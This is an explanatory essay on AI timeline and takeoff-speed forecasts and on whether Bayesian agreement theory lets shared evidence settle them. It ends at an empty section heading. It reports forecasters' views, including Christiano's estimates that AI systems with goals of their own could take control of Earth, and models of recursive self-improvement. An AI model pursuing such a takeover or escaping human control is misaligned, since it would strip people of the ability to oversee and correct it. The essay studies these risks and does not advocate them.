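# Can shared evidence resolve disagreement about AI timelines and takeoff speed?

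## What the forecasters disagree about

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated level of capability or impact. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, or from that ability to large changes in the world. Forecasters have argued about both for well over a decade, and at the end of 2026 informed people's answers still differ by decades. The disagreement matters to governments and AI developers because a plan for upheaval in two years is very different from a plan for upheaval in forty. Whether shared evidence can resolve it, and whether people who still disagree might choose the same plans, depends on what exactly they disagree about.

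A timeline is hard to interpret unless the forecaster says which event it predicts. The event is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable cognitive work at least as well as people. Some forecasters set a higher bar, AI that matches the top human experts in virtually all cognitive tasks. Others forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes civilisation on a large scale. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives the examples of AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress or made half of all people permanently unemployable.

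Forecasters also differ in which milestone they are predicting. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish three: when a capable system first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when firms put it into widely used products; and when it begins to affect productivity, labour markets or national security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right.

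### Rival measures of takeoff

Takeoff is harder to define than a date, and its best-known measures differ. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom measures the time between human-level AI and superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people in virtually every domain. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months to years, and a slow one decades to centuries. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who helped invent the training of AI models on human ratings, proposed an economic measure in 2018. He calls takeoff slow if economic output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At recent growth rates the world economy needs more than twenty years to double, so Christiano's "slow" takeoff would still be the fastest growth in history. Sarma and colleagues point out that the two measures can disagree. If AI improves enormously inside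 a laboratory before anyone deploys it, the period Bostrom measures is nearly over before economic statistics show any effect.

Ajeya Cotra, who has forecast AI progress since 2020, proposes another measure in *Not all short timelines are created equal*, on the blog Planned Obsolescence. It uses the average pace at which scientists and engineers have improved physical technology (batteries, materials, robots, spacecraft) over the last twenty years. Cotra asks how many years of progress at that pace each calendar year would bring if AI became able to do all their intellectual work in 2028. She prefers this question because "AGI" and "superintelligence" are both vague, and because it is hard to say how clever a system is without saying what it could accomplish.

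Forecasters disagree widely about takeoff speed. In the classic fast view, AI that automates AI research starts a feedback loop and becomes vastly superhuman within months. Physical technology barely advances during that time, but then inventions that would have taken people centuries arrive within months, weeks or days. In the slow view, the loop must also include the physical side of making AI, so the same transformation takes years and gives visible signs beforehand. Cotra suspects that many sceptics expect no takeoff at all, and think automated science will only speed research up modestly or keep it from stagnating. Even within one scenario, takeoff can look fast or slow depending on what is measured. AI's cognitive abilities might improve smoothly from 2026 to 2029 while physical technology barely changes at first and then advances rapidly.

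### Forecasts at the end of 2026

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which companies automate their own AI research and superintelligence soon follows. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would likely arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development much. They mean, roughly, AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers in the world if it could not use both. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given a 50% chance that this would happen before 2029. The group moved its forecasts earlier because METR, an evaluation organisation, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, largely thanks to AI.

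Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, expects a longer wait. His median for full automation is 2040, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a late-November interview with Erdil and Kokotajlo.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the view of AI behind both forecasts. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they count as "normal" despite the great changes they brought, and contrast this with visions of AI as something like a separate species. They give no date for AGI, but in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Asterisk essay written with three of the *AI 2027* authors, they say they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for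 us to work on?*, Narayanan maintained that the framework is correct unless and until some discontinuity occurs, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Even then, he argued, no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

Larger groups' forecasts fall in between. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. Lee (2026) reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the Forecasting Research Institute polled its standing panel of experts and experienced forecasters in April and May 2026, and their median date for AGI was 2050. The institute defines AGI as AI that beats top-decile experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site with an easier test for AGI, the median was about 2033 early in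 the year. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog reported that it was February 2033 on 4 September.

Christiano's recent statements have drawn the most attention, and they are mainly about AI takeover. In the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). By a takeover he means that AI systems with goals of their own are in charge on Earth, and that a person who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military (quoted in Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). Days later, in an interview with Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development does not slow, and the risk of takeover within that year nearer to 10% than to 1%. He put the risk over three years near 50%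 if AI companies take no proactive steps, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026). The takeover figures can't be compared directly with forecasts of AGI dates, because they combine a timeline with a judgement about whether people would lose control.

### Earlier dates, and a gap that remains

Nearly all forecasters have moved their dates earlier. The Metaculus median fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. In surveys of AI researchers, the date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between 2022 and 2023. Erdil's earlier median, for the automation of all remote work, was 2045. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of forecasts and found that most groups, including AI researchers, had expected slower progress than occurred.

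Even the most bullish forecasters, though, lengthened their timelines and then shortened them within about a year, while reading much the same news. When *AI 2027* appeared, Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen had medians of 2028, 2031 and 2031 for "strong AGI", AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, but faster and more cheaply. Later in 2025, in their joint essay for Asterisk, they gave 2030, 2035 and 2033. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which they released that December, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than their previous model had. By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

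Forecasters still disagree. Their central estimates in December 2026 include 2027, 2033, 2040 and 2050, and Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate of half a century is later still. Individual forecasters are often very unsure too. Ord, who thinks lasting expert disagreement is itself a reason for a broad distribution, told Forethought readers that his median for transformative AI was 2038 and his 80% interval ran from 3 to 100 years.

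Some of the gap is certainly a matter of definition. In the 2023 survey, the median date for the "full automation of labor" was 2116, which is 69 years later than the date for machines that outperform people at every task. Sarma and colleagues attribute this partly to meaning, since they take full automation to require economic deployment as well as ability, and partly to the framing of the question. If both questions concern only what machines could do, the answers are very hard to reconcile, because machines that outperform people at every task could also do every occupation. Either way, a change of wording moved the answer by three times the distance between 2027 and 2050. Metaculus needs a test that somebody can check, and this narrower target probably makes its date earlier. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* predicts "AGI 2027" without a definition, and Lee reasonably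 wonders how anyone will score it.

But forecasters still disagree when they answer the same question. Patel reports that Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, while Kokotajlo put it at more than 50%. Both thought the difference was small, since either number calls for a serious plan. Using the same model doesn't remove the disagreement either. In August 2026, three members of the AI Futures Project entered their own parameters into a shared model and then adjusted the results by judgement. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model. Brendan Halstead thought its 70% chance of fully automated coding by January 2030 was too confident and cut it to 60%. The three work together and see the same data, so different definitions and private information can't explain much of their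 disagreement.

### RAND's three cruxes

Forecasters who agree on definitions still disagree about a set of cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a forecaster's view on the larger dispute. Sarma and colleagues identify three, which concern capability, diffusion and takeoff.

The capability crux is whether existing methods, given more computing power and data, will suffice for AGI. Those who think so point to scaling laws, the regular improvement of models as these inputs increase, which has held over several orders of magnitude. Doubters reply that current systems lack causal reasoning and an internal model of the world. A stronger objection is that such systems also could not invent the better designs that would supply what is missing. Higher benchmark scores will not settle this, because both sides expect them. Sarma and colleagues would instead look at whether models that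 cost $10 billion or more to train do well on tasks that are really new to them.

Forecasters disagree about diffusion, or how quickly AI will change how people live and work once the capability exists. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, whereas sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after American factories first adopted electricity. Those who expect fast diffusion think very capable AI will solve the problems of its own deployment. Their opponents cite regulation, liability, and the need to build robots and factories first. Quick uptake with little effect on national statistics would not settle the disagreement, because the same pattern would appear if integration were truly slow or if a transformation were in its early years and firms were still reorganising.

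The main disagreement about takeoff is over how fast AI will improve after it reaches human level at key tasks, and whether outsiders would notice in time to respond. Sarma and colleagues describe a third position, slower than the rapid and gradual ones already described. In this view, hardware, data or diminishing returns hold back progress, so a decade or more might separate fully automated AI research from superintelligence. The most direct evidence would be the share of AI research that AI performs. But a rising share would be ambiguous, because it may be needed just to keep progress at its present pace, and the best data are held inside the companies.

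The cruxes are harder to separate in the disputants' own arguments than in summaries of them. Sarma and colleagues cite Narayanan and Kapoor for what they call economic scepticism, which doubts that capability will quickly transform the economy and is compatible with almost any date for AGI. In the Asterisk essay, however, Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that strong AGI is a joint property of a system and its environment. They think nobody will build it in a laboratory, because building it requires a feedback loop with the real world. If they are right, slow diffusion also slows capability, so the date of AGI and the speed of economic change cannot be forecast separately. *AI 2027* expects the decisive acceleration to happen inside the companies. Much of the disagreement between the camps is therefore about how far AI can improve before it has to learn from the world outside.

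### Agreement on AGI that hides disagreement about takeoff

In an essay for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra explains why people who expect AGI soon can still disagree completely about how dangerous it is. A decade ago people argued about whether AGI was twenty years away or a hundred. Now even relative sceptics often say five or ten years, yet many of them are not alarmed. Cotra thinks this is because they expect a very slow takeoff, in which AI takes a very long time to transform the real world after AGI arrives. One person who says "AGI in 2029" expects an invention that keeps economic growth at 2% a little longer, while another expects it to be followed a few years later by something like the arrival of an advanced alien species.

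The difference affects almost every policy question. A country with a six-month lead in AI could impose its will on the rest if that lead became centuries in weapons technology, but not if it became only a few months. Slowing AI down appeals to someone who thinks it would give people time to absorb the technology of 2100 before that of 2200 arrives, but seems rather pointless to someone who doesn't expect progress that fast.

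Cotra's claim about what other people believe is a suspicion, and she cites no survey to support it. She also concedes that people who expect a slow takeoff tend to expect AGI later, and that people with the very shortest timelines often have a milder AGI in mind, which makes the takeoff they expect look longer than it is. The panel median of 2050 shows that forecasters still disagree about dates, too. Her argument does fit the experience behind the Asterisk essay. At a workshop in July 2025, members of the two camps spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none, although they disagreed wildly about the long run.

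### What it would mean to resolve the dispute

A disagreement between forecasters can be "resolved" in more than one sense. For example, forecaster A might give a fast takeoff a probability of 60% and forecaster B only 5%. In the most demanding sense, they resolve their dispute when they come to hold the same probability.

They might instead agree on what would count as evidence. Suppose both accept that a jump in the speed of AI research is four times as likely if a fast takeoff is coming as if it isn't. After observing the jump, A should raise the probability of a fast takeoff to about 86% and B to about 17%, so they still disagree widely despite interpreting the evidence in the same way.

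A and B might instead rank the available plans in the same order while keeping their own probabilities. If they care equally about the outcome, a precaution worth taking at a probability of 5% is also worth taking at 60%. But agreeing on probabilities does not guarantee that people will rank plans the same way. Sarma and colleagues observe that a government official and a venture capitalist may accept identical forecasts and still weigh security risks differently against the benefits of innovation.

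## When shared evidence forces forecasters to agree

Forecasters A and B start from illustrative probabilities of 60% and 5% for a fast takeoff. Whether evidence could bring them to the same probability depends partly on how far apart they start, but mostly on whether they read the evidence in the same way. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, separates these two things when it is in terms of odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, and the rule is:

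odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if a fast takeoff is coming, divided by its probability if one isn't. A starts with odds of 0.60/0.40, or 1.5, and B with odds of 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. Suppose they observe something that both consider 20 times as likely under a fast takeoff. A's odds rise to 30, a probability of 97%. B's odds rise to about 1.05, which moves B from 5% to 51%, still far below A. To get from 5% to 90%, B would need a likelihood ratio of about 171.

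| Likelihood ratio | A | B | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence yet | 60.0% | 5.0% | 55.0 |
| Both read 4 | 85.7% | 17.4% | 68.3 |
| Both read 20 | 96.8% | 51.3% | 45.5 |
| Both read 171 | 99.6% | 90.0% | 9.6 |
| Both read 1/20 | 7.0% | 0.3% | 6.7 |
| A reads 4, B reads 1 | 85.7% | 5.0% | 80.7 |

If both forecasters multiply their odds by the same number, A's odds remain 28.5 times B's, however much evidence arrives. Their probabilities converge only because no probability can go above 100% or below zero. Moderate evidence for a fast takeoff can widen the gap between their probabilities, as a likelihood ratio of 4 does. Evidence against a fast takeoff closes the gap sooner, because B's probability is already near zero and only A's has far to fall.

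Several weaker observations can together reach a ratio of 171, because the likelihood ratios of independent observations multiply. Four with a ratio of 4 each give 256. Observations are independent in this sense if, for someone who already knew whether a fast takeoff was coming, one would not help to predict the others. Four benchmark scores that rise for the same reason are not independent, so together they provide little more evidence than one.

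Now suppose that A and B disagree about what an observation means. A thinks it is four times as likely under a fast takeoff, while B thinks it is equally likely either way, a likelihood ratio of 1. A rises to 86%, B stays at 5%, and the gap widens to 81 points. After five such independent observations, A would be above 99.9% and B still at 5%. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly, because the rule doesn't specify what the likelihood ratio should be. This pattern is also common outside AI. *Diverging Opinions* (Andreoni and Mylovanov, 2012) observes that people who see the same evidence often draw opposite conclusions and polarise over time, and that their disagreement persists even when everyone is aware of it.

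### Agreement between people who share a prior

There is nevertheless a famous argument that reasonable people can't go on disagreeing like this. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal. A person's prior is the set of probabilities they would give to every possible state of the world before seeing any evidence. It includes how likely each observation is under each hypothesis, so two people with the same prior can read an observation differently only if they have different information. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

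The proof starts from the set of all states of the world compatible with what is common knowledge between the two people. Across those states the first person might have different bodies of evidence, but each leads to the same probability, p, because it is common knowledge that this person's probability is p. Someone who knew only that the true state was in this set would average over those bodies of evidence, and since each gives p, the average is p. The same reasoning about the second person gives q. Since p and q are both the probability of the same event, given the same set of states and the same prior, they must be equal, even if neither person knows what the other has seen.

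Two people can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. Aumann gives an example with four equally likely states, where an event happens in states 1 and 4. The first person learns only whether the state is one of 1 and 2 or one of 3 and 4. The second learns only whether it is state 4. If the true state is 1, the first person's probability is 1/2 and the second's is 1/3, and each can work out the other's number. They can still disagree because the second person can't rule out state 3, where the first person would not know whether the second's number was 1/3 or 1.

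Conversation removes this disagreement. The first person announces 1/2, which reveals nothing because they would announce 1/2 in any state. The second announces 1/3, which rules out state 4. The first then repeats 1/2. If the state were 3, the first person would now know it and would have announced zero instead, so the second rules out state 3 and moves to 1/2.

In *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982), Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that such exchanges always end in agreement if the two people share a prior and each has only finitely many possible bodies of evidence. They also showed that two people can repeat the same conflicting probabilities for any finite number of rounds before suddenly agreeing. A debate that seems stalled may therefore still be moving toward agreement.

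In this process, each person treats the other's number as a clue to what the other has seen. A LessWrong review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* points out that this differs from bargaining, where the two might bid 10% and 90% and haggle towards the middle. Reading the clue is hard for people, who may hear "70%" and not know what it implies. A probability also doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. In one of Aumann's examples, two people who initially consider every bias of a coin equally likely each toss it in private. Someone who gets one head in one toss puts the probability of heads on the next toss at 2/3, but so does someone who gets three heads in four tosses. Forecasters who want to agree would do better to exchange their evidence as well as their numbers.

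Agreement can also leave both people badly informed. The LessWrong review gives the example of two people who each roll a fair die in private. Whatever they rolled, both put the chance of a match at one in six. They learn nothing by announcing that number, but would know whether the dice matched if they showed them to each other. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that such cases are rare in a mathematical sense. A chapter of *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives a condition under which people who nearly agree are also close to the answer they would reach by pooling everything they know. Roughly, the condition is that each person's information is a substitute for the other's. The two dice are complements, because neither roll helps predict a match without the other. AI forecasters' evidence may well be complementary too. An insider's knowledge of how much AI speeds up research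 may be of little use for predicting economic growth until someone combines it with an economist's knowledge of how firms adopt technology.

### How much talking agreement takes

*The Complexity of Agreement* shows that two people who share a prior need at most 1/(δε²) messages to reach approximate agreement, regardless of how much either of them knows. Here ε is the largest difference they will tolerate, and δ is the chance they will accept of still differing by more than that. A 90% chance of agreeing to within 10 percentage points takes at most 1,000 messages, and a 99% chance of agreeing to within one point takes at most a million. Aaronson had started with the conjecture, which this result contradicts, that people disagree simply because the necessary conversation would be too long.

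As long as two forecasters disagree by more than ε, each message moves the listener's estimate by roughly ε, in a direction the speaker can't predict. An estimate that wanders randomly between 0 and 1 in steps of ε reaches one end after about 1/ε² steps, so the disagreement can last for only about that many messages. However, Aaronson's procedure for people with limited computing power could require more than 2^36,864 calls to its basic subroutines, even with ε and δ both at 1/2. He expected others to improve on that figure, and concluded that complexity is not the main barrier to agreement.

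This unpredictability gives a simple test of whether two people share a prior. In Aaronson's example, Bob gives useful quantum computers a 5% chance of arriving by 2050, and Alice replies that she gives them 90%. If they share a prior, she should expect Bob's next estimate to average 90%. It might be 85% or 95%, but she shouldn't be able to predict that it will be lower than hers. Likewise, if A hears B's 5% and still says 60%, A should expect B's next estimate to average 60%. Most people who have followed arguments about AI would instead expect B to say something much closer to 5%.

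### Whether honest people must share a prior

Cowen and Hanson (2004) argue in *Are Disagreements Honest?* that the key assumption is a common prior. Versions of the agreement result still hold when people are not quite certain of each other's opinions, or when they have many biases but also a "rational core" that tries to correct for them. These results don't hold if priors can differ freely.

Cowen and Hanson therefore ask what differences in priors people regard as legitimate. They call a disagreement dishonest if it arises mainly because people break the standards of rationality they apply to others. Most people seem to think they reason better than others. In one survey, 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. Suppose John thinks he reasons better than Mary, but accepts that if he had been Mary he would have thought the opposite.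 His belief then depends on who he is, not on any evidence about their abilities. People readily criticise such self-favouring beliefs in others, so Cowen and Hanson tentatively conclude that typical disagreements are dishonest, mainly through self-deception rather than lying.

Hanson (2006) goes further in *Uncommon priors require origin disputes*, arguing that Bayesians who agree enough about where their priors came from must have the same priors. For example, suppose A started at 60% because of an early career in programming, and B at 5% because of one in economics. If both accept that their choice of career had nothing to do with how fast AI will improve, it is hard to see why either should trust their starting number.

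Aaronson rejects the common prior even as an idealisation. A Sunday school teacher partly sets five-year-olds' prior over religions, rather than just giving them evidence for updating a shared one. Nothing seems to determine which prior everyone ought to share. Human genetics can't, because a prior must also cover the possibility of having been some other kind of creature. A mathematical rule that favours simpler worlds would depend on an arbitrary choice of programming language for measuring simplicity. Aaronson argues only that working out what one would believe with someone else's prior is very different from adopting that prior, not that every prior is rational.

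Aumann also thought his theorem might be evidence against common priors, since people who respect each other do disagree about probabilities. But he didn't find this conclusive, because such people may suspect each other of systematic bias.

The charge of dishonesty seems too strong for forecasters in general. Cowen and Hanson's evidence concerns how people rate their own abilities, and A might disagree with B without claiming to be the better reasoner. A transcript of a failed debate can't prove the charge against either side, since Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) show in *Rational dialogues* that any finite conversation, however crazy it sounds, is rational in some context. Still, A and B should both be able to explain where their starting numbers came from. If the explanation has nothing to do with AI, they have a reason to be less confident in those numbers, though this doesn't settle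 how far they should move towards each other.

### When different priors merge

If A and B have different priors, they might still come to agree by watching the same data for long enough. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem of this kind in 1962. Aumann's theorem instead covers people who share a prior but have different information. The main condition in Blackwell and Dubins's theorem is absolute continuity, which *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"* (Miller and Sanchirico, 1996) describes as agreeing on what events are possible. If A and B meet this condition, their probabilities for everything they have yet to observe will converge.

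QuantEcon's lecture *Merging of Opinions*, which includes a full proof, tracks the ratio of the probabilities that two people gave to the data so far. If the two agree on what is possible, this ratio eventually settles at a finite number above zero. New data would keep moving the ratio if they still made very different predictions, so their predictions must be coming together.

Without the condition, forecasters may never converge at all. If one person is certain that a coin lands heads 60% of the time and another is certain of 40%, no number of tosses will change either mind. Vovk (2023) proves a related result for such cases in *Convergence of opinions*: either two forecasters' predictions converge, or the data discredit at least one of them.

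Even when opinions merge, it can take a long time. QuantEcon simulated a coin that lands heads 65% of the time, watched by a sceptic who initially puts the chance of heads at 11% and an optimist who puts it at 89%. After 600 tosses, their probabilities for the next toss were only about one percentage point apart, but they still differed by 23 points on some claims about the whole future sequence. By QuantEcon's approximation, narrowing that gap to 5 points would take nearly 14,000 tosses.

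### Unlimited data without agreement

The merging theorem concerns predictions of future observations, but A and B want to know what those observations reveal about a fast takeoff. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows that people can come to agree completely about the observations and still disagree about what explains them, even with unlimited data.

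In the simplest example from Acemoglu and colleagues, the world is in one of two hidden states, and two people watch an endless series of signals. In the usual model, both know how often each signal appears in each state, so the long-run frequency reveals the state and they end up agreeing. The example adds a small amount of doubt to this model. Each person is almost certain that the frequency will be very close to a particular number, slightly different from the other person's, but allows a tiny chance that the signals mean nothing.

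Suppose the frequency settles on the number the first person expected. That person becomes nearly certain of the state. The second person, who expected a slightly different number, concludes that the signals are uninformative and returns to their prior. Before any data arrive, each is nearly certain that they will learn the truth and the other won't. If they started at 1/3 and 2/3, their final probabilities will be at least about 1/3 apart, whatever frequency the signals settle on.

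Applied to A and B, the same formula guarantees only that they end up at least about 5 points apart. The gap is that small if A becomes nearly certain that no fast takeoff is coming, while B dismisses the signals and stays at 5%. If A instead becomes nearly certain that one *is* coming and B still stays at 5%, they end up about 95 points apart.

It can be reasonable to doubt evidence because there is so much of it. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of inspectors looking for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at one site is strong evidence, and residue at three sites looks like proof. But if the inspectors find residue everywhere in the country, they should suspect their instruments.

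Not every small doubt leads to permanent disagreement. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that for any model in which people know what the signals mean, some vanishingly small doubt does. Whether a particular doubt does depends on how people treat surprises. If their uncertainty has thin tails, like a normal distribution, a surprising frequency still strongly favours the state whose expected frequency is closer to it, and people end up agreeing. If it has fat tails, like a Pareto distribution, the surprise is much weaker evidence, and they may keep disagreeing. Fat tails arise naturally when people are unsure whether their whole model is right. In the fat-tailed version of the example, the lasting disagreement also shrinks as the frequencies people expect get closer together.

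Two people's views can also stay similar for a long time and then diverge once they start relying on finer details of the data. All this weakens the usual defence of common priors, that long shared experience would produce them.

### Which assumptions AI forecasters meet

AI forecasters publish their probabilities, interview each other and write joint essays, so they come fairly close to having common knowledge of each other's opinions. But Aumann's theorem applies to a single event, and two forecasts of "AGI" often refer to different events. The theorem also requires forecasters to trust each other's statements, which is harder when some of them work for companies with a financial interest in the answer.

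AI forecasters almost certainly don't behave like Bayesians with a common prior. Even the three AI Futures Project colleagues who used the same model reached different answers. Kokotajlo and Erdil also fail Aaronson's test, because anyone can predict whose next estimate for full automation will be earlier.

A and B both consider a fast takeoff possible, but for their forecasts to merge, they must also agree on which whole sequences of observations are possible. A forecaster whose model leaves out some way AI could speed up research, or some bottleneck that could stop the speedup, has in effect given that possibility a probability of zero. Lifland sensibly guards against this by adjusting his model's results for unknown mistakes.

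The most serious problem is that nobody knows how likely the available signals would be under each hypothesis. Weather forecasters can check how often rain followed a certain pressure pattern, but A and B have no past takeoffs in which to check how often AI research sped up first. Each has to derive a likelihood ratio from a theory of how AI research works, so they are much more like the people in Acemoglu and colleagues' example than like two people watching a coin. At the July 2025 workshop, the two camps agreed about the near term but not the long run, as one would expect if they agreed about the signals but not about what the signals mean.

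A takeoff would also happen at most once. New benchmark results and measurements of research speed appear all the time, but from a thousand more benchmark results, A and B would mainly learn about the trend in those results, not how that trend is connected to a takeoff. The process may also change as AI does more of the research, so that the same observation means something different in 2028 than in 2025. Both the coin example and Acemoglu and colleagues' model assume that the process stays the same.

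Forecasts of dates are easier to settle. If someone gives a clearly defined event a 50% chance of happening by the end of 2027 and it doesn't happen, they have to move that 50% to later dates or to never, whatever their theory of AI. Forecasts of takeoff speed can't be checked against a date in this way until takeoff begins. Evidence from a fast takeoff in progress would probably have a likelihood ratio far above 171, and B would quickly agree with A, but on the classic fast view they would then have only months left to act. Evidence has to come earlier to help them plan, and they interpret that earlier evidence differently. They could at least write down their likelihood ratios before the next result arrives, which would show how much of their dispute is about starting odds and how much is about what the evidence means.

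## Why rival takeoff models fit the same data

A and B each need a theory of how AI research works to interpret new evidence about takeoff, and rival theories can fit most of what has happened so far. In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a workshop on AI research automation for AI company researchers, officials, academics and forecasters. Participants with strong views tended to expect either rapid progress to AI far more capable than people in every domain, or slower progress that would level off while AI still fell short of people in at least some key areas.

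*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that it will be hard to decide between the clusters in advance using empirical evidence, because each relies on assumptions that explain why contrary evidence is only temporary. For example, AI models at the time were bad at operating a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress could blame the software that connects the model to the computer and predict that performance will catch up once that software improves.

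Evidence that seems to favor fast progress also fits both views. AI can do a growing share of research tasks, and someone who expects fast progress could argue that each automated task speeds up the automation of the next. Someone who expects slow progress could reply that these tasks are unusually easy to describe and check, so automating them quickly only means reaching the next bottleneck sooner.

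The workshop's finding describes how people argued over a day and a half. Nobody there tested whether they would really refuse to change their minds. The assumptions are more than excuses, because each is part of a coherent picture of how automation might go.

### Four models of automated research

Toner and colleagues describe four such pictures because they found that participants who had different ones in mind easily talked past each other. In the "explosion" model, AI at first speeds up research by perhaps 20%, and the speed-up grows to 10-fold, 100-fold and then 1,000-fold as AI takes on harder tasks. Some tasks are hard to automate, but faster research soon makes it possible. In the "fizzle" model, AI also automates more and more of the work, but the extra research improves AI too little to keep the process going, so capabilities plateau fairly early.

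In the "Amdahl's law" model, AI takes over some activities, such as writing code and running experiments, but not others, such as devising new research programmes or operating data centres. The activities AI hasn't taken over then limit how fast progress can go. In the "expanding pie" model, people keep finding that further progress requires new kinds of work that AI can't yet do, so they remain central even though progress may be very rapid.

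All four models predict that AI will do more AI research than it does now. AI can do a very large share of research in both the explosion and the fizzle, and progress can be very fast in both the explosion and the expanding pie. So neither AI's share of research nor the current pace of progress is enough to identify the right model. The models differ mainly in what happens later, namely whether AI can do the remaining tasks and whether extra research keeps producing progress.

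### How the remaining work limits the speed-up

Amdahl's law is a formula from computer science for how much a whole job speeds up when only part of it does. If AI does a share f of the work s times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, then:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

The denominator is the time the job now takes, as a share of its original time. If AI does half the work ten times as fast, the job takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original time, so the whole job gets done only about 1.8 times as fast.

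| Share of work automated | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Most of the speed-up comes from automating the last part of the work. With infinitely fast AI, automating the first 90% makes research 10 times as fast, and automating the next 9% makes it 10 times as fast again. Suppose a company finds that AI has automated half its research, making research 1.8 times as fast overall. Someone who thinks the other half can't be automated will conclude that the speed-up is already close to its ceiling of 2, while someone who thinks the rest will soon be automated will expect it to grow far beyond 1.8. Both are using the formula correctly, but they disagree about the future value of f, the automated share of the work, which the company hasn't measured. In the expanding pie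 model, f could even fall while AI improves, because new kinds of human work keep appearing.

The formula also assumes that researchers need the same mix of work as before. If they can shift toward tasks that AI speeds up, the ceiling is higher.

### The returns parameter

Amdahl's law takes the speed of AI as given. An explosion requires a feedback loop, in which research improves AI and better AI speeds up research. Most quantitative models of this loop adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 for innovation in whole economies. Let E be software efficiency, meaning how much a developer can get out of a given amount of computing power ("compute"), and let R be research effort. Then:

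growth rate of E = constant × R^λ / E^β

The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as software gets better. The returns parameter, r, is λ divided by β. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling software efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on those chips, so R grows in proportion to E, and the equation becomes:

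growth rate of E = constant × E^(β(r − 1))

Growth therefore speeds up if r is above 1, slows if it is below 1, and stays constant if it equals 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls the first case a self-sustaining acceleration, because it needs no growth in human labour, chips or other outside inputs. Others call it a software intelligence explosion.

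If β is 1, each doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. The table shows how many months each takes if the first takes 12.

| Doubling | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12.0 | 12 | 12.0 |
| Second | 10.4 | 12 | 13.8 |
| Third | 9.1 | 12 | 15.8 |
| Fourth | 7.9 | 12 | 18.2 |
| Fifth | 6.9 | 12 | 20.9 |
| Sixth | 6.0 | 12 | 24.0 |

After five doublings, the doubling time has fallen to 6 months if r is 1.2 and risen to 24 months if r is 0.8. When r is 1.2, the equation gives infinite efficiency in less than eight years, although real software would reach some limit before then. When r is 0.8, software keeps improving forever, but more and more slowly.

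### Why early data barely separate the cases

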